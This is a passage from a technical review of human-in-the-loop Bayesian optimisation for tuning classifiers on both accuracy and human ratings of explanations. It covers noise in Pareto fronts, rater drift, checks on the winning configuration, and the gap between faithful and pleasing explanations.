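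$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{20} \approx 3.6$$

The errors don't have to be normal. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, note that all independent, continuous errors reduce to the same case, and their formula also gives 3.6. With three objectives, the expected number of points on the front doubles to about 7.3. With two objectives, the probability that one configuration comes top on both is 1 in 20, so noise produces a front of at least two points 95% of the time.

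A front with two objectives slopes downwards by definition, so a graph of the undominated points will show accuracy falling as the rating rises, whatever produced the data. Suppose every configuration has a true accuracy of 94% and a true rating of 5, and each accuracy measurement has an error of one percentage point. On average, the configuration with the highest measured accuracy will show 95.9% accuracy and a rating of 5, while the one with the highest measured rating will show 94% accuracy and a rating of 5.9. Noise alone makes better explanations seem to reduce accuracy by about two percentage points.

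The errors may not be fully independent, because one training run produces both the accuracy and the explanations. If a lucky run improves both, fewer points will be undominated.

False fronts have also appeared in simulated experiments. In *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011), the apparent front consisted of lucky outliers. At higher noise levels it still looked reasonable, but measuring its members again did not reproduce it. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) points out that someone choosing from such a set may pick an option that another member truly dominates. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) defines the real target as the front of the expected values.

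Some user studies analyse only the ratings on each participant's front. *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does this for 37 participants. *Fly Away* (2025), a study of air-taxi displays, uses such ratings to compare people who felt simulated motion with people who didn't. Ratings selected for being high overstate how good the designs are. Comparing groups is safer if both rated the same number of designs equally consistently. If one group's ratings are noisier, its selected ratings tend to be higher. In the example with 20 equal configurations, doubling the rating error raises the expected best rating from 5.9 to 6.9.

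#### What would establish a trade-off

The experimenter has to measure the two ends of the front again: P, the most accurate configuration, and Q, the highest-rated. Each is retrained several times from different random starts, and the rater marks the new explanations. The original scores are left out because luck in those scores helped P and Q get selected. There is good evidence of a trade-off between P and Q if one 95% interval shows that P is more accurate and another shows that Q is rated higher.

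With five new runs of each configuration and the errors assumed above, the intervals extend about 1.5 percentage points and 0.7 rating points on either side of the estimates. If the true differences were 2 percentage points and 0.9 rating points, the experiment would confirm both only a little more than half the time. Ten runs of each would raise this to about 95%, but would take 200 minutes of training and 720 marks, as many as a search of 20 configurations. Even then, an untried configuration might be better than both P and Q.

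### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging more marks reduces only the errors that are independent between marks. Suppose a configuration's rating in the dog and cat task is the mean of 36 marks, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is one point. Those errors alone give the rating a standard error of 0.17. If the rater's mood also shifts all the marks together, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.53, and collecting ten times as many marks in the same mood reduces it only to 0.50.

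*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for the human judgements that developers use to train language models. Shifts in a rater's state average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but not if they persist in one direction. Adding raters also helps less when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 raters are only about as informative as four independent ones.

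Gradual drift in a rater's standards can hide progress or create the appearance of it. If the rater becomes a point stricter while the configurations improve by a point, the ratings stay flat. The optimiser then overestimates the early configurations relative to the later ones and may return to them. A rater who becomes more generous makes later configurations seem better than they are.

In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) measured how ratings change when the design stays the same. Their 74 participants took simulated rides in a self-driving car over three days. Most saw displays of what the car had detected and planned. After the first day, an optimiser continued to adjust the display for some participants, while others kept their first-day design. In the group with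 fixed designs, ratings of appearance and usefulness fell markedly but perceived safety hardly changed, so a single correction for drift would not have fitted every question.

Ratings improved in the group with continued optimisation, but the optimiser may not have caused all of the improvement. Average mental workload in this group fell from 7.3 to 4.9 on a 20-point scale by the second day, and then only to 4.4. Colley and colleagues call this pattern "novelty-like" and attribute part of the benefit to repeated exposure. The optimiser made only one adjustment a day to a display with 16 settings, and people may simply have liked seeing something new. Adding a third group that received random adjustments could have tested this explanation.

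Consistent ratings can also measure the wrong quantity. In *BlurDriving* (2026), an optimiser adjusted blur effects over 19 rounds in a virtual-reality driving task. How safe people felt depended strongly on their mental workload and had little to do with how safely they drove. If the goal is safe driving, collecting more of these ratings only makes the estimate of perceived safety more precise. The paper reports the same pattern among its Pareto-optimal designs and concludes that the optimiser preserved meaningful trade-offs. But noise alone also produces undominated designs, so confirming those trade-offs would require repeated measurements.

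### Unstable preferences in practice

Ou's doctoral thesis *The Intelligence in the Loop* (2023) reports two studies in which people judged simplified 3D models. The aim was to remove as many polygons as possible without spoiling the model's appearance. In each round, a rater scored each of four versions from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or 0 for faulty geometry. A preferential optimiser used the resulting ranking to generate the next four.

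| | Field study | Laboratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 2 professional 3D artists | 20 people, 4 of them with over a year's industry experience |
| Rating sequences | 134 | 200 |
| Average number of rounds | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Ended with a satisfactory result | 16 (12%) | 97 (48.5%) |

In one round, an artist gave two identical models a 4 and a 1. The artist told Ou that the ratings depended on earlier models, and admitted tending to give one model in each round a terrible mark. The artist had also sometimes stopped giving high scores after deciding on a different objective. In another case, an artist gave all four versions of a wheel a 5, having missed a fault on the back of one.

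Ou and colleagues note that optimisation methods often treat a reversed choice as noise. That works reasonably well when the rater overlooked something. It doesn't work when the rater habitually gives one bad mark per round, because that mark depends on what else is on the screen, or when the rater's objective has changed, because the earlier answers are then out of date.

Ou also tested whether ratings improved over time. Of the 79 laboratory sequences with at least four rounds, 36 were stationary, meaning they fluctuated around a stable level. Only four of the other 43 had a significant upward trend. This is limited evidence of failure, because the usual two-sided trend test gives a p-value of about .08 for a four-round sequence even when the average rating rises throughout. The average also includes versions that the optimiser tried for exploration, so it can stay flat while the best version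 improves. Without a comparison group, the studies can't separate the raters' errors from faults in the optimiser, and Ou acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

People also differ in when they call a result good enough. In *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023), 60 people tuned text summaries, photo colours or 3D models. Novices' results were as good as experts', but novices were more easily satisfied. The paper also reports that more expert participants went through more rounds. The statistics in Ou's thesis support this for photos (p = .008) but not for text (p = .953) or 3D models (p = .751). Each task had only six or seven people at each level of expertise, so these comparisons could easily miss a real difference. An "I'm satisfied" button evidently measures the rater's standard as well as the quality of the result.

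### Models for drifting and differing raters

A surrogate model can allow for drift by treating old ratings as less relevant. One common method multiplies the kernel by a factor that shrinks with time:

$$k\big((x,t),(x',t')\big) = k(x,x')\,(1-\epsilon)^{|t-t'|/2}$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the rounds in which the rater judged the two configurations, and $\epsilon$ sets how fast the rater's opinions drift. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a rater's opinions of the same configuration 20 rounds apart have a correlation of 0.60.

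Uncertainty about an old configuration therefore grows again, and the acquisition function may eventually select it again. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) shows that this forgetting keeps the upper confidence bound from becoming permanently overconfident. The exploration weight can then stay constant, instead of growing as it does in the schedules for a fixed objective.

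*Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports robust results for a related method in simulated molecular design, where the weights on several properties changed smoothly. It also lists simpler remedies, such as discounting old data, keeping only a recent window and restarting after a change. It cautions that real preferences may change abruptly, as the artist's did.

Forgetting old ratings loses a lot of information in a short search. Keeping only the last ten of 20 ratings discards half the data, and 20 ratings are too few to estimate the speed of drift well. The model is also fitted to the rater's latest opinions, which may reflect fatigue. If the rater has become stricter but still wants the same things, it is better to keep all the data and subtract a shift estimated from repeated ratings of a reference explanation.

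With several raters, the experimenter must decide how much to pool their answers. Suppose half the raters give a low blur setting a 9 and a high one a 3, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives a medium setting 6.5. A pooled model recommends the medium setting, because each extreme averages only 6. A separate model for each rater would find the setting that rater scores 9, but it would have to start without data, the "cold-start" problem that *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* calls a key limitation of Bayesian optimisation.

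A compromise is to model each person's score as a shared function plus a personal deviation. Predictions for a new rater then start from earlier raters' scores and depend more on the new rater's own scores as they accumulate. If raters differ only in how generous they are, the deviation can be a single number per person. To find out which model is appropriate, the experimenter can have a few people rate the same five or six configurations before the search. If different people rated different configurations, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a high score came from a generous rater or a good classifier.

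### Checking the winner

The table gives the price of the main checks in the dog and cat task.

| Check | Main error it addresses | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by predicted mean | Luck in single ratings | No marks |
| Re-rating three finalists, then the winner again | Selection bias | 144 marks |
| Ten hidden repeats | Unknown noise and drift | 360 marks |
| Random search of 20 configurations | Gains that any search would show | 720 marks and 200 minutes of training |
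| A separate search for each rater | Differences in taste | 720 marks and 200 minutes of training per person |

Choosing by predicted mean needs no extra ratings, but it depends on the model. In the earlier example with real differences, a model with the correct noise level would reduce a top rating of 6.3 to about 5.7, which is right on average. If the error were set to 0.1 instead of 0.5, the model would leave the rating almost unchanged. Daulton and colleagues similarly suggest using predicted means to decide which of the tried configurations are on the front, and warn that the result depends on how well the model fits. Their method of averaging over possible fronts during the search also depends on the model's fit.

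Re-rating corrects the winner's score without relying on the model. One round is not quite enough when there are several finalists, because picking the best new rating brings back some of the bias. With three equally good finalists and an error of 0.5, the best re-rating is still about 0.4 too high on average. Choosing the winner first and then collecting one more rating to report avoids this bias.

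These ratings could have been used for more search instead. Schneider and colleagues describe earlier experiments on 118 datasets in which setting aside separate data for the final choice made the results worse, because less data remained for tuning. In the quantum-control simulations, two procedures that kept re-measuring candidates during the search also produced worse fronts. Most of the repeats are probably best saved for a few finalists.

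The experimenter can measure a rater's noise with hidden repeats, which means showing stored explanations again without telling the rater and comparing the two ratings. The spread of the differences measures noise, and a consistent rise or fall indicates drift. Measuring noise well takes quite a few repeats. If three pairs give an estimated error of 0.5, the true error could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9, and with ten pairs the range is still about 0.35 to 0.9. Ou recommends occasional repeats but points out that they add rounds and that using them to check consistency assumes stable preferences.

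The final ratings should use pictures that weren't used in the search, because the winning configuration may suit the original 12 unusually well. The rater shouldn't know which configuration produced which explanation. The experimenter can also mix in the default configuration with the finalists and show them all in random order. In paired comparisons, the side of the screen on which each explanation appears should be random too. *Exploration of Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Kim, 2025) lists a tendency to pick the left-hand option among the biases that could affect a search. These precautions require no extra ratings if the experimenter is re-rating the finalists anyway.

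These precautions show whether the winner is good, but not whether Bayesian optimisation was the reason. In Ou's comparison of answer formats, average direct ratings rose by between 0.03 and 0.35 during the session, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every participant used an optimiser, so the rise could partly reflect growing familiarity with the task. A random search with the same number of evaluations provides a baseline. If its configurations alternate with the optimiser's in the same session, the participant's learning, fatigue and changes of standard affect both methods alike.

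The experimenter then blindly re-rates the winner of each search and compares only the new ratings. If all configurations were equally good, the best rating in each search would be about 5.9, and the new ratings would average 5. One rater provides only one such comparison. If the difference between the two winners varies from person to person with a standard deviation of one point, 20 raters are enough to estimate the average advantage to within about half a point.

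## Experiments that tune classifiers for accuracy and explanation quality

Three studies published between 2018 and 2024 had people judge explanations as part of the search for a good classifier. The earliest timed people instead of asking for their opinions.

### Decision trees that people can follow quickly

A decision tree is a classifier that applies a series of tests to its input, such as whether a mushroom has a smell, and follows the results to a prediction. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) looked for trees that were both accurate and easy to follow. Researchers often estimate how easy a tree is to follow from a proxy, such as the number of tests it contains. Lage and colleagues doubted that anyone knows the right proxy in advance, and cited a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones, so they measured how long people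 took to work out what a tree would predict.

They trained 500 trees per dataset with random settings and kept those above an accuracy threshold, so all the training was over before anyone saw a tree. In each round, participants saw a drawing of one tree and a list of feature values, and had to give the tree's prediction. The score of a tree $M$ was

$$\text{score}(M) = t_{\max} - \bar{t}(M)$$

where $\bar{t}(M)$ is the average response time and $t_{\max}$ is a cap that excludes outliers. A Gaussian process predicted the response time for every tree that nobody had seen yet. The next tree was the one with the lowest $\mu - \sigma$, which is the upper confidence bound reversed because shorter times are better.

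The kernel compared trees by how important each feature was in each one, rather than by their training settings. Two trees that relied on the same features therefore counted as similar even if very different settings had produced them. This comparison works for any fixed collection of trained models.

In one dataset, the task was distinguishing edible from poisonous mushrooms. Decision trees could classify every validation example correctly, but the accuracy threshold was 95%. Accuracy above the threshold was not rewarded, so the search could have chosen a tree that misclassifies one mushroom in 20.

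#### Results with people

Lage and colleagues ran the search once on the mushroom data, with 9 participants, and once on census data, with 7. The census task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The participants were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning. Each search had 10 rounds, and each participant answered eight questions about each tree. Response times fell over the rounds to about the level of the trees that scored best on the proxies, which participants saw at the end. More than 85% of the answers were correct. With so few people, the differences were not statistically significant.

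Practice may explain part of the fall. To check this, one person took the same quiz ten times and became about two seconds faster, a small change compared with the differences between trees, though a test of one person is weak evidence. However, participants had the most practice by the time they saw the trees the proxies ranked best, so practice can't explain why the search did as well as the proxies.

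The search ended with small trees and short paths for the mushroom data, but with trees that used few features for the census data. Lage and colleagues take this as a sign that different kinds of simplicity matter for different data. That would be a good reason to involve people in the search, but the evidence is only one run per dataset.

A simulation supports the same idea more firmly. The researchers treated one of four proxies as the true measure of ease, then chose trees by another. The wrong proxy sometimes ranked the truly best tree very low. Estimating the right proxy from a few examples could work better than calculating the wrong one accurately. This favours asking people a few questions over optimising a convenient formula. But the only noise in the simulation came from using few examples, and people's response times also vary for other reasons.

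#### The crowdworker pilot

Lage and colleagues had hoped to recruit people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a pilot, they timed two groups of crowdworkers on two different trees. The ± values in the table are standard errors.

| | Tree with medium paths | Tree with long paths |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 24 |
| Mean time | 31.6 ± 3.0 s | 30.9 ± 2.3 s |
| Median time | 26.9 ± 3.8 s | 30.3 ± 2.8 s |

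Which tree was faster depends on whether the means or the medians are compared. With this much variation, a study would need about 370 people per tree to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-second difference between two trees. At the pilot's rate of $2 each, that is about $740 per tree. Even with the pilot's small groups, a complete search would have cost around $1,000.

Much of the variation probably came from differences between people, because a different group judged each tree. In the main experiment, the same people judged every tree, so a slow reader was slow on all of them, which made the comparison between trees fairer. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model, who are likely to be more patient and to know the task better.

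### Image classifiers tuned by their raters

Chandramouli and colleagues asked participants for their opinions instead of timing them, and used a neural network too complex to follow by hand instead of decision trees. The 12 participants were students and staff at Aalto University in Finland. Each took part in two runs of 20 rounds to tune the dog and cat classifier. The 12 pictures all showed chihuahuas in the narrow run, and a mix of chihuahuas, basset hounds and beagles in the broad run. In both runs, qNEHVI tuned the dropout rate, the learning rate and the blur setting (sigma).

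Along most participants' Pareto fronts, ratings rose by around 2 points while accuracy fell by up to 2 percentage points. The most accurate classifiers reached about 97%, so the largest loss would raise the error rate from about 3% to 5%. A couple of the fronts contained only one or two solutions.

#### Two comparisons on new pictures

The researchers then used each participant's highest-rated configuration from each run to make explanations for 40 new pictures. Participants rated and ranked these explanations alongside those of a baseline, without knowing which was which. In a second comparison, the researchers kept only the participant's sigma and used the same accurate classifier throughout.

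| | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline classifier | Tuned for accuracy over 20 rounds | The same |
| Baseline sigma | Tuned over 20 rounds by the experimenter, for good segments | 0.8, a common default |
| Personalised version | Participant's classifier settings and sigma | Baseline classifier with participant's sigma |
| Ratings against baseline, narrow run | Higher (p < .01) | Higher (p = .043) |
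| Ratings against baseline, broad run | Higher (p < .01) | Higher (p < .001) |
| Rankings against baseline | Preferred (p < .001 and p = .003) | No significant difference |

The first comparison is good evidence that the search raised the ratings, because it uses new ratings of new pictures. But the experimenter had set the baseline's sigma by judging how well the software divided up the pictures, and participants' ratings had no influence on the baseline. The result therefore shows that tuning with participants' ratings improves those ratings, but not that Bayesian optimisation beats random search with the same number of ratings.

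In the second comparison, the participant's sigma helped mainly with breeds that had appeared during tuning and was about as good as the default for the others. This doesn't show that the classifier's settings produced most of the gain in the first comparison, because the two baselines used different values of sigma and the experimenter's value may have been a poor one. Testing the participant's classifier settings with the default sigma would have separated the effect of the settings from the effect of sigma.

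Chandramouli and colleagues also report that explanations transferred better to breeds the participant had seen while tuning. In the first comparison, however, the baseline's ratings were higher for those breeds by a similar amount (interaction p = .941 in the narrow run and p = .238 in the broad one), so breeds such as Chihuahuas may just be easier to explain well.

It is also unclear how specific the results were to each participant. When asked which feature of the animal mattered most, 11 of the 12 participants said the head and the other said the face. Before tuning, they had all practised on 30 examples and learned the "ideal" rating after each one. This probably made their ratings more consistent, but it also taught them the researchers' standard. Researchers could test this directly by showing each participant explanations from another participant's configuration. If participants liked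 these as much as those from their own, one shared configuration would serve everybody, and nobody else would need to spend 6.5 hours rating.

#### Whether the fronts prove a trade-off

Chandramouli and colleagues write that the fronts demonstrate a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *Interactive personalization for explainability via human-in-the-loop multi-objective Bayesian optimization*, a related master's thesis from Aalto, says more cautiously in its abstract that the two "may constitute a trade-off". Because noise alone produces a front, evidence for a trade-off has to come from the size of the differences and from repeated measurements.

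The evidence on the ratings is fairly good. If all 20 configurations were equally good, a gap of 2 points would require each average rating to have an error of about 1.1 points. That is a large error for an average of 36 marks, although shifts in mood would add to it. The new ratings in the first comparison support the same conclusion.

The evidence for a loss of accuracy is weaker. The researchers trained each configuration once and measured its accuracy on about 810 validation images, so a difference of 2 percentage points is about 16 images. In the earlier example of 20 equally good configurations, an error of one percentage point was enough to create a gap of about 2 points by chance. The new images tested only the explanations, and the paper does not report retraining the configurations at the two ends of any front.

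Another reason to doubt the trade-off is that sigma affects the explanations but not the accuracy. If the most accurate classifier happened to be paired with a poor sigma, the front would show high accuracy with a low rating, even though a better sigma would raise the rating without reducing accuracy. To establish a trade-off, the experimenter would first have to find the best sigma for each classifier. The study therefore shows that ratings can be improved, but not whether improving them requires giving up accuracy.

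### A pathologist grades cancer classifiers

The third study, *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*, used an expert and a much harder task. The classifiers had to infer the genetic subtype of a breast cancer from tissue images, which pathologists find difficult. In the first four experiments, accuracy ranged from 33% to 43%. Almost half of the images belonged to one subtype, Luminal A, so on images with the same mix of subtypes, always answering "Luminal A" would have been more accurate.

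The researchers then used Bayesian optimisation to tune batch size (the number of images per training step), dropout rate and learning rate for accuracy. They kept three of five models, all with an accuracy of 0.38. For each model, a pathologist graded explanations of three images per cancer type from 0 to 5, on a scale the pathologist had written. A 0 meant the highlighted area was missing or lay completely outside the tissue, and a 5 meant it fitted relevant areas such as the carcinoma. The paper shows the grades for one image.

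| Model | Batch size | Dropout rate | Learning rate | Accuracy | Grade for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.404 | 0.00175 | 0.38 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.405 | 0.00100 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.425 | 0.00019 | 0.38 | 1 |

The researchers selected the model with the best grades and used accuracy or loss only to break ties. They then narrowed the ranges of the settings and repeated the process. In the procedure the paper describes, the surrogate model predicted only accuracy, so the grades influenced the search only through the choice of models and the narrower ranges. The paper nonetheless presents the pathologist's assessment as guiding the Bayesian optimisation.

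A joint search, like the one by Chandramouli and colleagues, would have fitted a separate surrogate model to the grades. Narrowing the ranges by hand gives no predictions for untried settings and is hard to reverse. Halving each of three ranges leaves an eighth of the space after one round and a sixty-fourth after two, so a few unlucky grades could permanently exclude the best region.

Models 1 and 2 have similar settings but very different grades for the example image. One image is weak evidence, but if this were typical, the random start of training might affect the explanations more than the settings do, and a surrogate model would then be poor at predicting grades from settings. Training each configuration two or three times before the pathologist sees it would show whether this is a problem.

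The paper shows three images for which the optimised model's explanations look better than the original's. It gives no average grades for new images, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also describes the classification results as suboptimal and says that even experts can't always help in complex domains.

### Successors without a live rater

Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025), in *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, cite Chandramouli and colleagues and also tune for explanations, but aim to avoid human feedback. They apply three explanation methods to the same network and measure how far the methods agree on which features matter most. The search optimises this agreement together with the prediction error.

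In one version, they convert each objective to a desirability between 0 and 1 and take the geometric mean. A prediction error of 0.1 or less scores 1, and an error of 0.7 or more scores 0. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a rank correlation of 0.5 or less scores 0. A network with an error of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8 gets desirabilities of 0.67 and 0.60, and an overall score of

$$\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.60} \approx 0.63$$

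A zero on either objective makes the whole score zero, so excellent accuracy can't make up for explanations that disagree. In the example task of predicting California house prices, the paper describes one region of settings with accurate predictions but poor agreement, and another that was competitive on both.

The agreement score favours networks that behave almost linearly. For a purely linear network, with the zero reference input used in the experiments, all three methods give each feature the same value, its weight times its input. Nearly linear networks may well be easier to explain, but the methods would agree just as perfectly on a linear model that relied on the wrong features.

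*o-MEGA* (2025) searches over explanation methods for a text-matching task, again without live raters. It recommends occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records how the output changes. Occlusion's overall score of 0.819 is the average of 0.963 on one criterion and 0.675 on the other, so a different weighting might have favoured another method.

These searches are cheaper and easier to repeat than searches that use human ratings, but they may lose something important, depending on what the ratings measured.

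### What an explanation rating measures

The ratings in the dog and cat study depend only on where the shading is. Shading that covered exactly the dog would get the top rating even if the classifier did not use the dog to make its prediction. The same problem applies to the pathologist's scale, which gives higher scores when the highlighted areas match the tumour.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives the edge detector as an extreme case, because it draws outlines that can look like an explanation but never uses the model. The paper adds that plausibility measures unfairly mark down a faithful explanation if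 the model itself works in an implausible way.

Suppose a network has learned to recognise chihuahuas partly by the leads they wear. The table shows the network's score for "chihuahua" when the software hides parts of a picture.

| Visible part | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Dog only | 0.2 |
| Lead only | 0.6 |
| Dog and lead | 0.9 |

SHAP gives each segment its average contribution over the possible orders of adding the segments. The dog adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The lead adds 0.6 or 0.7, so its value is 0.65, and SHAP shades it far more strongly than the dog. This explanation is faithful to the classifier, but the rater gives it low marks.

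Suppose a different sigma makes the software merge the dog and the lead into one segment. That segment gets the full 0.9, and the shading covers the whole dog plus a thin strip of lead. The rating goes up, although the network is the same and the explanation is less informative. A search that maximises the rating would favour this sigma.

A low rating is also hard to interpret. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, notes that an explanation can look unreasonable because the model or the explanation method is faulty, and that people can't tell which by looking at the explanation.

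| | Model used the animal | Model used something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | High rating | Low rating, which exposes the model |
| **Explanation that always shades the animal** | High rating | High rating, which hides the problem |

Ratings are therefore useful for choosing between models if the explanation method is faithful and stays fixed. Each setting of the explanation method that a search can adjust gives it another way to raise the rating without improving the model. This risk was limited in the dog and cat study because sigma was the only such setting.

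The researchers in the cancer study took a bigger risk when they chose among three explanation methods. They rejected SHAP because the regions it highlighted were scattered over both tissue and background, and Grad-CAM because it highlighted areas outside the tissue and gave inconsistent results. They kept LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses, because only its pictures were good enough to show the pathologist. But a classifier with an accuracy of 0.38 may have relied on the background, in which case the rejected pictures could have been the faithful ones. The researchers acknowledge that the models' poor performance may have caused the poor explanations.

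#### How often pleasing and faithful explanations differ

Faithfulness cannot be measured directly, but researchers can test an explanation by deleting the pixels it highlights first. If those pixels matter to the model, its confidence should fall quickly. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applied this test to two versions of Grad-CAM on 200 test images. Deleting pixels in the standard version's order reduced the model's confidence about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. The other version produced sharper but less faithful maps, because they left out context that the network used. When the network was given only the regions highlighted by the sharper maps, its confidence dropped by 97% on average.

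People may well prefer sharper explanations. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four explanations of each image. They favoured a method that divides the image along its visible structure, and in discussions they said this was because its presentation was clear and crisp, which is the aspect of an explanation that sigma changes. The method also did well on automated scores in the paper's other experiments, so crispness doesn't have to reduce faithfulness.

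*ConEx* (2026) reports a method that beat eight alternatives on a dataset of bird photographs, both in deletion tests and in tests that restore the important pixels first. It also led in an evaluation of understandability, so explanations can be both pleasing and faithful. But these studies compare finished methods. They don't show what happens when a search tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest rating, which is when ratings and faithfulness are most likely to diverge.

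Deletion tests are also imperfect. A classifier's confidence may fall only because a picture with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

#### Whether raters notice a bad model

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested whether explanations help people spot models trained to rely on a misleading signal in the images. Participants saw explanations and said how likely they were to recommend each model. Those who didn't know about the signal didn't conclusively reject the faulty models with any explanation method. Among those who knew, only the participants who used one method, TCAV, conclusively rejected them.

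*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) counters in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for this purpose. It compares the explanations of models that rely on a misleading signal with those of models that don't. Both papers could be right, because explanations of faulty models may differ measurably from those of sound ones even if people don't recognise what the difference means.

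A model can predict accurately even when its explanations reveal little about the property it predicts. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict people's ratings of image authenticity. Several types of network predicted the ratings well. But VGG networks, the family that includes the dog and cat classifier, did so mainly by tracking image quality, so their explanations revealed little about authenticity.

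An experimenter can test a rater in the same way. For example, they could add a small coloured tag to every training picture of a chihuahua, train a classifier on these pictures, and mix its explanations in with the others. If deletion tests confirm that the classifier relies on the tag but the rater still gives its explanations high marks, the ratings can't be trusted to expose shortcuts. Testing with one extra classifier takes ten minutes of training and 36 marks.

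Asking people about trust doesn't test whether an explanation matches what the network computed. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated explanations from classifiers trained in three ways. They said whether each explanation gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They couldn't see what the network had computed, so they could only judge whether the information seemed sufficient.

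### Fitting explanations to human bias

Herman warned about this in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), before any of the three studies appeared. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences and knowledge. People understand and trust models more easily when the models match their expectations. Human evaluation can therefore reward an explanation for matching a user's mistaken expectations.

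Herman was mainly concerned with research as a whole. Methods that score well with people get published, other researchers copy them, and the field gradually adapts to human biases without anyone intending it. A Bayesian optimiser could similarly adapt to one person's biases within 20 rounds.

This position paper reports no experiments and doesn't estimate how large the effect is. A simple explanation isn't necessarily manipulative. Nobody can use a perfectly faithful account of millions of network weights, so any explanation meant for people has to leave things out. Herman accepts this and asks for control over how much faithfulness is lost.

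One of Herman's proposals is to produce the most faithful explanation the format allows, perhaps a decision tree 40 questions deep, and then cut it to ten questions for human readers in a separate step. Comparing the two trees shows how much faithfulness is lost. In the dog and cat task, this would mean choosing sigma with a faithfulness test and using the ratings only to choose between classifiers or ways of displaying the result.

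Herman also suggests writing the user's expectations into the objective. Let $m$ be the model's prediction, $u$ what the user expects, and $e$ the prediction that the explanation implies. Herman's extra term is $C(u - e)^2$, where $C$ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how strongly the user trusts their own judgement. Adding it to the usual squared error gives

$$(m - e)^2 + C\,(u - e)^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad e = \frac{m + C u}{1 + C}$$

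Suppose a model values a house at $300,000, the user expects $240,000, and $C$ is 0.5. The formula's best explanation then implies a value of $280,000, which is $20,000 less than the model's. The experimenter can see this distortion and remove it by setting $C$ to zero. Maximising a rating may involve a similar compromise, but the experimenter can't see its size. Herman admits that a person's expectations are hard to collect, and that any bias left out of the formula would remain.

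### Scores based on what people can do

Task-based scores are one reply to Herman. Participants in the study by Lage and colleagues had to work out a tree's prediction, which had a correct answer, so they couldn't reward the tree for looking sensible. The explanation was also perfectly faithful, because participants were looking at the model itself.

For neural networks, Lage and colleagues proposed showing people a small decision tree that imitates the network near one example and agrees with it on at least 90% of nearby points. They tested this only in simulation. In a test with people, a fast response time would mean that the tree was easy to follow, but the person would still be wrong about the network wherever the tree disagreed with it.

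Their score also counted only response time, so someone who guesses quickly makes a tree look easy. With two possible answers, about half of the guesses will be right. This did little harm in their experiment because most answers were correct. A safer score would combine speed with correctness or discard trees that people often misread.

Prediction tasks work less well for pictures of animals. A person who recognises a chihuahua can predict that the classifier's label will be "chihuahua" without looking at the explanation, and if the classifier is 97% accurate, they will be right 97% of the time. The test would need many pictures that the classifier gets wrong, but a random sample of 100 contains only about three.

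The most serious objection is that people who can predict a model's output may still use the model badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of features and in whether their workings were visible. People were better at predicting the output of a visible model with few features, but no better at following its advice when it would have helped. Seeing the workings even made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because there was too much information to take in. A search that minimised the time people take to predict a model's output might well choose such a model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general warning.

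#### Prediction tests by language models

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) give the prediction task to a language model. They search with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests programs, instead of Bayesian optimisation. The agent repeatedly rewrites a model that predicts numbers from tables of data. Each version gets one score for accuracy on 65 datasets and another for how many questions about its behaviour a language model can answer correctly after reading a text description of it. The questions include what the version would predict for a given input and which input would produce a given prediction.

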